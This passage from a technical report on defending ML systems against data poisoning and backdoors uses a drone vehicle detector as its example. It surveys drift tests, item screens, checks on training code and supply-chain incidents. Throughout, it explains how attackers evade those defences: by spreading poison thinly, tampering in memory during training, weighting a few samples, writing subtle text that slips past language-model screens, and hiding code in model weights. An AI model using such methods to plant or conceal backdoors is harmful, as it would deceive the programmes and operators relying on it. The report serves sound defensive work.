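Earlier deliveries are the easiest data to obtain for comparison, but which ones the programme uses affects what it can find. Suppose an attacker spreads 250 relabelled lorries evenly over eight quarterly deliveries of 5,000 images, starting after the programme has accepted a clean set of 100,000. Comparing each delivery with the previous one can reveal the attack only at the first delivery, because all eight contain the same share of false labels. Comparing each delivery with the original set gives an expected z of only 1.1. After correcting for eight tests, the chance of any alarm over the two years is about 33%. Pooling all eight deliveries and comparing them with the original set raises the chance to 75%, but by then the programme has retrained the detector several times on poisoned data.

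Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes each arrangement misses even with unlimited data. A comparison of two neighbouring periods misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per period. A fixed reference misses later ups and downs that average out within each period. A reference that grows as new data arrives can hide changes from before the comparisons began. In one experiment with periods of 100 items, a fixed reference of 100 items missed a repeating pattern that a reference of 150 detected. Running several comparisons with different periods therefore leaves fewer changes that an attacker could make undetected.

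The same blind spots can help analysts ignore expected changes. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, comparing single days mostly detected differences between weekdays and weekends, while comparing whole weeks mainly detected the leak. For the vehicle detector, comparing this winter with last winter would remove much of the effect of snow.

Testing every delivery also creates more chances of a false alarm, which methods based on e-values address. An e-value is a running measure of the evidence that data has changed. If the data has not changed, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often staff check it. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) simulated drift by falsifying more and more labels over time. Its tests detected the change much sooner than a test that used only the labelled items, and raised no alarm on unchanged data. Falsifying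 labels is also a form of poisoning, and the test result would not have shown whether the change was drift or poisoning.

### Drift or attack

NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change points to drift and abrupt change to an attack. For the vehicle detector, the rule works if a contractor puts 250 false labels into one delivery of 5,000, which produces a z of 8.6. If the contractor spreads those labels over two years, z is about 1.1 per quarter, and under the rule the change would be mistaken for drift if anyone noticed it. The rule also fails if the drones move to a new theatre where 35% of the vehicles are military trucks. The first honest delivery then produces a z of about 26, three times that of the single-delivery attack, and would be mistaken for an attack.

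How much an abrupt change proves depends on how often one happens for ordinary reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that moves, new sensors and similar events cause one in a quarter of all deliveries, that one delivery in 100 contains an attack, and that half of all attacks cause an abrupt change. Then

odds of attack = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.02

and only about 2% of abrupt changes come from attacks. For a programme that rarely changes anything, the figure would be much higher.

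It is more informative to ask which part of the data has changed. The probability of any image and label can be split in two:

P(image, label) = P(image) × P(label | image)

A move to the desert changes the first term because the images look different. It shouldn't change the second, because a civilian lorry should still be labelled as a civilian lorry. Staff can check this by relabelling a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If one label in 20 is false, a sample of 59 images will usually include at least one false label. A new truck model or new labelling instructions can also change the second term, but the programme should have a record of either.

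Other evidence comes from where the change appears and whether anything else explains it. The table compares a legitimate move with two kinds of attack.

| Evidence | Move to a new theatre | Contractor falsifies labels | Enemy paints its own trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling | Agrees with the delivered labels | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Sources affected | Every supplier working there | One contractor or annotator | Every source that sees the trucks |
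| What changes | Background, light and vehicle mix together | Labels on one kind of vehicle | One marking, on vehicles with one label |
| Deployment records | Explain the timing | Do not explain it | Do not explain it |

The painted trucks are the hardest case, because even satellite images would show the same squares. An enemy might also have an ordinary reason for the markings, such as helping its own pilots recognise its vehicles. The data can't show why the squares appeared, so the programme would need intelligence to find out.

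A well-informed attacker could also time the tampering to coincide with a move to a new theatre. When the truck share has just jumped from 20% to 35%, nobody can tell from the totals whether tampering caused five of those 15 points, and the old reference set no longer applies. The safest course is to keep the new images out of training until staff have built a reference set for the new theatre.

Many programmes retrain on whatever data looks most unfamiliar. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied this practice in malware detection. They assumed that an attacker could supply harmless, correctly labelled files carrying a trigger, and that the defender would add the most unusual ones to the training set. The resulting backdoors could get malicious files past both the classifier and the drift detector. With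 some drift detectors, adding more poison made the attack less successful, because the retrained detector began to flag files with the trigger as unusual. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the unfamiliar items before training on them.

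## Screening individual items for signs of poisoning

A few hundred tampered images barely change the averages of a large dataset, but each one may still look odd on its own. A screen is software that gives every image or text a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the recognition rate (the share of tampered items flagged) but also the false-alarm rate. Some screens examine only the item itself, while others examine how a model trained on the suspect data processes it.

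### AutoDetect

Liezenga and colleagues, whose patches had little effect on vehicle detectors, also designed AutoDetect, a screen for finding patched images. It needs only the images, so a programme can run it before training the detector.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. The researchers trained the network on everyday photographs from MS COCO, a large public collection, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes more accurately than unfamiliar patterns.

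The software rebuilds each image, measures the error at every pixel and averages the errors over small squares, called slices, of 25 by 25 pixels. A patch of that size covers only 0.6% of a 320-by-320 image, so an average over the whole image would hide it. The image's score is the average error of its worst slice:

e_max = largest value, over all slices, of (1/625) Σ (errors of the pixels in the slice)

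To decide whether this is suspiciously high, the software first does the same with some clean images and fits a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to all their slice errors. It flags a new image if

Φ((e_max − μ)/σ) > t

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value. Liezenga and colleagues suggest setting t to 0.95 or higher. This doesn't mean that 5% of clean images will raise a false alarm. An image of this size contains 87,616 overlapping slices, and the worst of them will naturally be well above average. A programme has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean images of its own.

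The method needs few clean images from the programme's own field. For military vehicles, the researchers used 99, which an inspector could check in about 50 minutes. Training the autoencoder itself on images from the collection under test did not improve the results.

For the test, they copied every test image in three collections and put a coloured patch at a random place on each copy. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1. The table compares AutoDetect with PAD, which locates and removes patches; PaDiM, which looks for defects in factory products; and TRACE, which checks how consistently a trained detector responds to an image. The researchers copied TRACE's scores from the TRACE paper, which has none for military vehicles.

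| Method | MS COCO (everyday scenes) | VOC2007 (everyday scenes) | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | – |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

Three other methods from factory inspection did no better than guessing on MS COCO. They suit images that are nearly identical except for a defect, and photographs of outdoor scenes vary much more than that. AutoDetect does only slightly better than PAD on military vehicles, and PAD needs no clean images. But PAD is so slow that the researchers could run it on only a tenth of the MS COCO test images.

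Half of the images in these tests carried a patch, compared with one in 400 in the vehicle detector's training set. The AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but a high AUROC can make a screen look better than it would be in use. If the AUROC of 0.941 carried over to the vehicle detector, about 5,900 of the 99,750 clean images would score higher than a tampered one, on average. Liezenga and colleagues also report 95% accuracy on VOC2007, but with one tampered image in 400, a screen that never flagged anything would be 99.75% accurate.

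The patches were also visible, and detection depended heavily on their size. With 25-pixel slices, the AUROC on MS COCO fell to 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.527 for a 15-pixel one. Smaller slices improved detection of the 15-pixel patch, but the AUROC for a 10-pixel patch was only 0.632 even with slices of matching size. The researchers doubt that patches so small could poison a model, but when they attacked YOLOv10 with 30% of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate.

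A chequerboard was the easiest pattern to detect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest, probably because it has less contrast. An orange square on a lorry's roof is a single plain colour and might be only a few pixels wide in a drone image, so AutoDetect could well miss it. AutoDetect would certainly miss a false label on an unaltered picture, because it doesn't use the labels. The researchers also didn't test whether removing the flagged images would keep a backdoor out of the model.

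### Looking inside the trained model

A trigger that looks unremarkable in an image may stand out in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes from the image. The last layers mostly encode the features the model uses to choose a label. The model labels both a real military truck and a civilian lorry with an orange square "military truck", but it might use the shape of the cab and cargo bed for the first, while it would use the lorry's features and the square for the second.

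*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) turned this idea into a screening method. The defender trains the network on the suspect data, collects the last hidden layer's activations for all images with one label, and reduces each image's activations to a few numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the images into two groups. If the label is poisoned, one group should contain most of the poisoned images.

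The difficulty is that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs some measure of how distinct the groups are, such as the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an image's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the images in the other group. An average score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, which suggests poisoning. But *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores of clean sets sometimes overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored among the highest. For the vehicle detector, only 250 of the 20,000 images labelled "military truck" have been tampered with, so k-means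 might well separate summer pictures from winter ones instead of tampered images from clean ones.

Spectral signatures, from the same year, don't require two clear groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start by training a network on the suspect data. For each label, they average the activations R(xᵢ) of all images, subtract this average from each image's activations, and find the direction v in which the results vary most. Each image gets the score

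τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − average) · v)²

which is high if the image lies far out in that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains the network again. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks likely. For a limit of 250, that means 375 images from every label, since the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose.

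Tran and colleagues also worked out when this is certain to work, given unlimited data. If a share ε of a label's images is poisoned, and σ² is the most that the activations of either the clean or the poisoned images vary in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

When 5% of the images are poisoned, the formula requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart. For the vehicle detector's trucks, where ε is 1.25%, it requires a distance of about 22σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rarer poison is harder to find.

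Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label made the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. The method removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them. After retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data did. Scoring the raw pixels instead of the activations did not work, so a programme using this method has to train a model on data it distrusts.

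These attacks used simple triggers and false labels. Spectral signatures did far worse against poison designed to blend in. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method found none of the poisoned images in most of the sets and about half in one, even though the researchers had told the software which label to search. Researchers are still developing the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process computer code.

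### The conformal test

Esfandiari and colleagues tried to end this contest between attacks and screens by proving that any effective attack is detectable. Their test flags an image if a model trained on known-clean data and one trained on suspect data share no plausible label. To decide which labels are plausible, software computes a score A(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly, and ranks it against the scores of n other images with their labels:

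p(x, y) = (number of scores at least as high as A(x, y)) / (n + 1)

A label is plausible if its p exceeds a threshold ε. Suppose the clean model gives a marked lorry p = 0.60 for "civilian lorry" and 0.02 for "military truck", and the suspect model gives the reverse. With ε at 0.05, each model has one plausible label, the two labels differ, and the test flags the lorry.

The mathematics assumes that the data is exchangeable, meaning that any order of the items is equally likely. The correct label is then plausible with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For two independent clean datasets,

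P(no plausible label in common) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)²

which is 9.75% when ε is 0.05. Flags should therefore be uncommon if neither dataset is poisoned. New images from another theatre would break the assumption, because they don't come from the same source as the clean data, so drift could cause many more false alarms.

The rest of the proof follows from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. They call an attack effective on an image if the attacker's label was implausible for the clean model and is the only plausible one for the poisoned model. The two models therefore share no plausible label for that image. The result holds however clever the attacker is and however much computing power they have, but only for attacks that meet the definition. A backdoor that left both the correct label and the attacker's label plausible would not meet it, and could still make the detector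 report some marked lorries as trucks.

In experiments with photographs of traffic signs, with ε set to 0.05, the test missed 3.5% of triggered images and raised no false alarms when 0.2% of the training images were poisoned. When 0.01% were poisoned, it missed 27.5%, although the backdoor still worked on 88% of triggered images. Lowering ε to 0.01 raised these miss rates to 15.4% and 43.8%, respectively.

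All these rates come from images that neither model had trained on, but a programme would want to screen the training images themselves. The suspect model has already learned from those images and their labels, including any accidental errors. If it has memorised a mislabelled truck, the test may flag that truck too, so the published false-alarm rates may be too low for this use.

### Screening text for language models

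Some recent screens for text have performed very well against conspicuous poison. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, screen the examples that developers use to fine-tune a language model. For each example, their software computes the gradient, which describes how the example would change the model's parameters, for the layer that produces the output. It then breaks the gradient down into independent patterns of change and measures the strength σⱼ of the 16 strongest. The score shows how evenly the change is spread over them:

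pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score high. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is because such an example has to make the model respond to the trigger while preserving its normal behaviour, which takes more kinds of change. The software sets the threshold in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

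The tests covered four attacks on each of four question-and-answer datasets, with about 10% of the examples poisoned, and mostly used the open model Llama-2-7B. The screen flagged every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and models trained on the remaining text never gave the attacker's response. It also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share was varied from 1% to 90%. Screening takes 20–50 milliseconds per example, so 100,000 examples would take about half an hour to an hour and a half.

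The false alarms varied much more. Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores from 70% to 99.9%. Since recall was 100%, the screen must have wrongly flagged 8–10% of the clean examples in one collection and less than 0.05% in another. The poison was also easy to spot. Every poisoned answer contained the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so a search for repeated phrases would probably have found it.

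Screens do much worse when the poisoned text looks ordinary. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested text meant to give a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, country or religion. One screen looked for unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model to judge each example. Both caught 100% of the poison in a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, but only 0.1% to 5.8% of the subtle text, even when the researchers told the judging model how the attack worked. The same kinds of screen wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned.

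Draganov and colleagues also tried activation clustering and spectral signatures. After either screen, the fine-tuned model still named the attacker's choice as its favourite in 30–78% of answers. The researchers applied the screens to the output of a separate text-comparison model, not to the activations of the model in training, so this wasn't quite a test of the 2018 methods. In their main tests every example was poisoned, so the screens had no clean majority to use for comparison. The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, not the number of poisoned examples, so it would probably fail for someone who controlled only 250 examples among 100,000.

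Screening mostly failed in two studies from autumn 2026. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a judging model on poisoned examples written as ordinary questions and answers, and most configurations detected none of the examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with high perplexity, on the theory that triggers make text less predictable. With a false-alarm rate below 5%, the filter caught between 0% and 2.8% of the poison, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

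A second filter in the same study flagged examples on which a partly trained model had a high loss. Its AUROC was between 0 and 0.029, far worse than guessing, because the poisoned examples almost always had lower losses than the clean ones. A filter for unusually low losses would have separated them almost perfectly. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to flag high or low losses, and flagging both roughly doubles the false alarms.

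### How many flags are right

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose a screen for the vehicle detector has a recognition rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 225 of the 250 tampered images and about 4,990 of the 99,750 clean ones. The share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) = 225 / (225 + 4,990) ≈ 4%

where r is the recognition rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the tampered share of the dataset.

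Catching all 250 tampered images would raise the share of flags that are right only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and at a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, half of the flags would be right. In text, if GradSentry still caught all of 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, about 3% of its flags would be right at the false-alarm rate on its worst collection and over 80% at the rate on its best.

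The number of flags by itself is weak evidence of tampering, because a clean set of 100,000 images would produce about 5,000 flags and the tampered set about 5,210. To tell the two apart, a programme would have to know its false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. A sample of 2,000 reference images is too small for that, so somebody has to look at the flagged images.

Reviewing every flagged image at 30 seconds each takes about 43 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole dataset. Inspectors who recognise every tampered image they see would find 225, compared with about 13 if they spent the same 43 hours on randomly chosen images.

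Checking only whether tampering has occurred takes far less time. A random sample of 68 flagged images, which takes 34 minutes to check, has a 95% chance of including a tampered one. Without the screen, inspectors would need to check 1,190 images for the same chance, which would take ten hours. If they recognise only one tampered image in five, they need to check about 350 flagged images, compared with 5,960 from the full set. Once they have found a few lorries with orange squares, they can search the entire dataset for that marking, which may also reveal the 25 tampered images that the screen missed.

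These savings depend on the recognition rate, which the programme doesn't know for an attack it has never seen. Reviewing flags is more productive than random inspection only if the screen's recognition rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. In Draganov and colleagues' tests on subtle text, the judging model didn't meet this condition and the word-frequency screen barely did. If a screen misses an attack completely, inspectors spend about 42 hours reviewing its flags and find nothing. A test team can measure the screen with the same altered images it uses to measure inspectors, and inspectors should spend some of their time on images that the screen did not flag.

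Running two screens and reviewing only the images that both flag would greatly reduce the number to review if the screens' errors were independent. With two screens like the one above, about 200 tampered and 250 clean images would remain, so 45% of the flagged images would be tampered. But a clean image unusual enough for one screen to flag will often be flagged by the other, so the gain would be smaller. The programme would also miss nearly twice as many tampered images as with one screen.

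A programme short of inspectors could discard every flagged image without review. It would lose about 5% of its data and leave 25 tampered images in the set. Those 25 might be too few for the attack to work, since 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models, but nobody has shown that the same holds for vehicle detectors. The clean images lost would also tend to be unusual, such as the few photographs of an enemy's newest truck. Inspectors should review at least the unusual images before anyone deletes them.

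## Checking the training code, software tools and model files

A detector can have a backdoor even if all 100,000 images and labels are genuine. Anyone who can change the software that loads the images, alters them and trains the model on them can add the orange squares during training.

### Tampering that leaves the stored data clean

Training scripts normally alter images in memory, such as by cropping or flipping them, to add variety. An insider could add a few lines that paste an orange square onto one in every 160 images of civilian lorries and change the label to "military truck". If the training set contains 40,000 such images, the model would train on 250 tampered images in each pass. The script can pick different lorries each time, so over 30 passes the model would train on about 7,500 tampered images, none of which is saved as a file. The stored images and labels stay unchanged,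 so their hashes still match and inspecting them would not reveal the tampering.

A change to the settings can be smaller still. Developers often give rare kinds of image a larger weight w in the loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

If w is 50 for five tampered images and 1 for all the others, those five affect the parameters about as much as 250 tampered images with a w of 1 would. A random sample of 1,190 images has a 6% chance of including any of the five. But the model might memorise those five images instead of learning the square, so the attack is less certain to work.

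The script that resizes images between storage and training gives an attacker the same opportunities, as does any library that the training code calls. A programme's own code may be a few thousand lines long, while the libraries it uses can contain millions of lines that nobody in the programme has read. Someone who tampers with a popular library reaches every project that uses it, but probably knows little about any one of them. A backdoor tailored to the vehicle detector is therefore more likely to come from an insider, although malicious library code could also stay inactive until it processes a label such as "military truck".

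A pretrained model may have been tampered with on another organisation's computers, where the programme has no records. An attacker can also edit the finished detector's parameters or replace the whole file. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, also let an attacker run any program on the computer that loads the file, because the computer rebuilds the model by carrying out instructions in the file. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's edition of multinational guidance on AI supply chains, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them.

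Malware can also be hidden in the parameters. Overwriting the eight least significant bits of a 32-bit floating-point parameter changes its value by at most 0.003%, so a detector with 25 million parameters could carry 25 megabytes of hidden code with practically no effect on its accuracy. Another program has to extract and run that code, so the method is more useful for getting malware past a virus scanner than for changing the detector's output.

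### Compromises of machine-learning software

The case closest to the vehicle detector is the attack on Ultralytics. Ultralytics is a library for training YOLO object detectors, the family that Liezenga and colleagues poisoned. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub, where its developers keep their code. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) explains that the name of the proposed branch contained commands, which one of the project's automated workflows ran. The commands planted malicious code in a cache of files that the project reused when building releases. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, but the finished package contained a program that mined cryptocurrency.

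Version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Within three hours a user of Google's Colab computing service reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Others complained of processors running at 100%, and after nearly nine hours somebody pointed out that the package didn't match the source code. The package stayed online for about 12 hours. The next version, also malicious, came through the same workflow and stayed up for an hour. Two days later the attacker uploaded two more versions, which stayed up for about eight hours each. These uploads used an old access token that nobody had revoked, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

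LiteLLM, a library through which programs call language models, had more than 95 million downloads a month when attackers uploaded two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* describes code that stole passwords and cloud keys. In the second version, this code ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. The malware was discovered because a bug made it launch copies of itself until its victims' machines crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*.

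Such attacks have continued. In *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in November that attackers had released two malicious versions of the package in about half an hour.

These attackers wanted money or credentials, and the reports do not describe any altered model. Stolen credentials could still give a thief write access to a programme's training data. More importantly, victims noticed the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks because the malware overloaded their computers. A few lines of code that relabel one lorry in 160 would not overload a computer, so 12 hours is a poor guide to how long such tampering would last. In 2024, a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool, was in published releases for about five weeks before an engineer found it while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

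### Checks from the source code to the drone

A programme can begin with its own code. Whoever changes a script or settings file should sign the change, and a second person should read and approve it. These checks offer little protection if an attacker can steal the credentials for both. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that hackers had used stolen access tokens both to push malicious LiteLLM packages and to approve them. Reviewers should therefore confirm each approval with a physical key that malware on a developer's computer can't copy. They should also reject files they can't read. The xz-utils attacker hid the malicious code in a binary archive, which is why PyPI advises projects not to accept such files from contributors.

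Flaws can also return after a successful review. Snyk shows that Ultralytics fixed the weakness in its workflow on 14 August 2024 and reintroduced it ten days later, more than three months before the attack. An automated test for the old flaw would have a good chance of catching its return.

The next step is to fix the version of every dependency (every library the code relies on). The programme records each version number and SHA-256 hash, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Developers whose computers fetched the latest version of Ultralytics on the night of 4 December got the cryptocurrency miner, while those with a recorded hash of an earlier version did not. A programme could also wait two weeks before adopting any new release, which would have avoided all four malicious Ultralytics versions but not the malicious versions of xz-utils. Waiting also delays security fixes,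 so someone has to be able to approve urgent ones early.

A recorded hash of an older version protects better than the publisher's signature on a new one. Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* reports that attackers who compromised elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data pipelines, stole signing keys and published a version almost indistinguishable from the official one. That version was online for about 12 hours. TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month* reports that a user spotted encoded code in the release and warned the maintainers.

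The programme should also keep an inventory of components, known as a bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists every library with its version, supplier and hash, including the libraries that other libraries depend on. An AI bill of materials adds datasets and pretrained models. An inventory can't detect tampering, but it saves time once someone else has detected it. In April 2026, attackers tampered with the training framework PyTorch Lightning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the advisory in which the framework's makers told anyone who had installed version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3 to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. A programme whose inventory covers each training run could list the affected models within minutes. The inventory should include security scanners and build tools too, since LiteLLM's token leaked through one.

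The malicious code in Ultralytics was added during the build, the process that turns source code into an installable package, so reviewers would have missed it even if they had read every line of the source code. Builds should therefore run on a freshly installed machine with no network connection or shared cache, using only the recorded components. If two teams build the package separately and compare hashes, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way to avoid detection.

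Many packages now come with an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow built them and from which source. In the Ultralytics attack, the last two malicious versions had no attestations, which helped investigators see that the attacker had uploaded them directly. The first two malicious versions had genuine attestations because the project's real workflow had built them. An attestation therefore doesn't show whether an attacker tampered with the build process.

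Training needs the same isolation, although an air gap doesn't stop malware from changing labels in memory.

Model files from outside should go first to an isolated computer, where staff can scan them and convert them to a format that stores only numbers. Such formats prevent a file from running code when it loads, and NCSC-NZ considers that they rarely have significant disadvantages. However, the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

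Once the detector has passed its tests, the custodian hashes the model file and signs the hash together with the dataset's root, the code version and the inventory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that several people authorise each release and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model is the approved one. Engineers usually compress a model to suit a drone's processor, which changes the file, so the testers need to test the compressed version and the custodian has to sign it.

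The last check takes place on the drone, which hashes the model file and refuses to load it without a valid signature. Checking a 100-megabyte file takes a fraction of a second. An attacker could disable the check by altering the software that performs it, so the drone also needs verified boot. In verified boot, a protected chip checks the start-up software, which then checks the next program, and so on up to the one that loads the model. Older versions still have valid signatures, so the drone should also reject any version older than its current one. Since someone might change the parameters in memory after loading, Banerjee and Aarne suggest repeating the hash check while a model is in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

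### Training the model again

An independent team can use all these records to repeat the training with the same data, code, settings and random seed. If the resulting file matches the released one bit for bit, nobody has edited or swapped the released model, and the original training used no undisclosed data. But if the recorded images are poisoned or the recorded script adds orange squares, both models will have the same backdoor and the files will still match.

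In practice, runs often fail to match even without tampering, because computers round the result of every calculation and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which they combine the partial results can vary from run to run. A different type of processor or version of a library may also split the sum differently.

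The differences are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the result of the last. In a simple model, each step adds a relative difference ε between the two sets of parameters and enlarges the existing difference by a share g:

difference after k steps = ε × ((1 + g)ᵏ − 1) / g

Suppose ε is one in ten million, roughly the precision of a 32-bit number, and g is 0.1%. If the vehicle detector trains on 64 images at a time, one pass takes 1,563 steps, after which the two runs differ by about 0.04%. After 10,000 steps, or just over six passes, the formula gives a difference of more than 200%, so the two sets of parameters no longer resemble each other. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and some networks are much more stable than others.

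If the parameters differ this much, the team can only compare how the two models behave. If honest retraining usually produces a detector that disagrees with the original on 2% of test images, the team might accept disagreement on up to 3%. But a test set without orange squares doesn't trigger the backdoor, so a backdoored model would pass at any tolerance wide enough for honest runs.

One remedy is to make training runs exactly repeatable. The team uses the same type of processor and the same library versions, and sets the software to add numbers in a fixed order. This slows training, and the programme has to keep matching hardware for as long as it wants to be able to check the runs. This is often feasible for a detector small enough to train on one processor, but large models that train on thousands of processors are much harder to reproduce. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't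 repeat a training run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for more research on deterministic training. The team can also get matching results from different processors by calculating with extra digits and rounding at agreed points, but this takes more time and requires some additional records.

Another remedy is to repeat only short stretches of training, before the differences have time to grow. The original team saves a snapshot of the model every 100 steps. A verifier loads a snapshot, repeats the next 100 steps and compares the result with the next snapshot. With the numbers above, untampered runs would differ by about 0.001%. A script that tampers with 0.25% of the images might not produce a much larger difference. If the parameters move by 1% in 100 steps and the tampered images account for 0.25% of that movement, they cause a difference of 0.0025%, only two or three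 times the rounding error. Mislabelled images may have a larger effect, since the model gets them wrong at first, but a programme would have to measure it.

Thirty passes take about 46,900 steps, or 469 stretches. If the script tampered throughout the training, repeating a single stretch could expose it. If the attacker tampered in only one stretch, repeating 47 stretches would take a tenth of the computation of full retraining and have a 10% chance of including the one affected. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' language models faded slowly when training continued on clean text, so an attacker would do best to tamper near the end. The verifier should therefore always repeat the last stretches and choose the others at random.

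For a detector with 25 million parameters, one snapshot takes up about 300 megabytes, including the running averages that the training software keeps, so 469 snapshots take up 141 gigabytes. Saving a snapshot at every step would take 14 terabytes. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, one snapshot would take up 840 gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect that recording every step of such a model's training would create major storage bottlenecks.

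A cryptographic proof of training lets a customer check that a model resulted from a particular dataset and procedure without seeing either or repeating the training run. The trainer must produce the proof, which takes far more computing than the training itself, so the method is limited to small models for now.

For the vehicle detector, a programme that has paid for a second training run on a clean, isolated system can simply put the second model into service and discard the first. The two models then don't need to match, because the second is free of any tampering confined to the original computers or model file. An attacker who expected this would target the second team's computers instead.

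### The multinational guidance of March 2026

The 13 March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains that NSA lists among its own publications is a revision of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance from October 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* describes NSA as one of the partners that joined the Australian agency in releasing it.

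The guidance asks organisations to require and maintain both kinds of bill of materials. They should also keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and repeat those steps for each new version. Suppliers should have to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes made in March. The revision added sections on performance testing and on quarantining outside data until someone has tested it. It also replaced a claim that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning with a more cautious reference to "several organisations".

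The guidance lets each organisation decide which measures to put first, and sets no numerical standards. Its advice on reproducible builds is too optimistic for trained models. It suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and check it with a checksum. This works for ordinary software, but it works for a trained model only if training reproduces the model bit for bit, because a single rounding difference changes the checksum.

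### When a supplier will not disclose its data or code

Suppliers often treat their data and code as trade secrets. A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract, and NCSC-NZ advises organisations to include security requirements in it, such as a right to audit. A supplier that won't hand over its files may still let a cleared inspector visit its premises to examine them and repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training.

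If the supplier refuses that as well, it can still hash its data, code and snapshots and deposit the signed root with the buyer without disclosing what the files contain. If the detector later misbehaves, the supplier can't pass off clean substitutes as the original files, because they wouldn't match the root. Proving that the model came from those files would still require repeating some of the training.

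A buyer can also reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other. If one detector reports a marked lorry as a military truck and another doesn't, an operator has a reason to look again. The comparison fails if both suppliers started from the same backdoored pretrained model, so the buyer should at least require each supplier to disclose which one it used.

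## Testing the trained model for hidden behaviour

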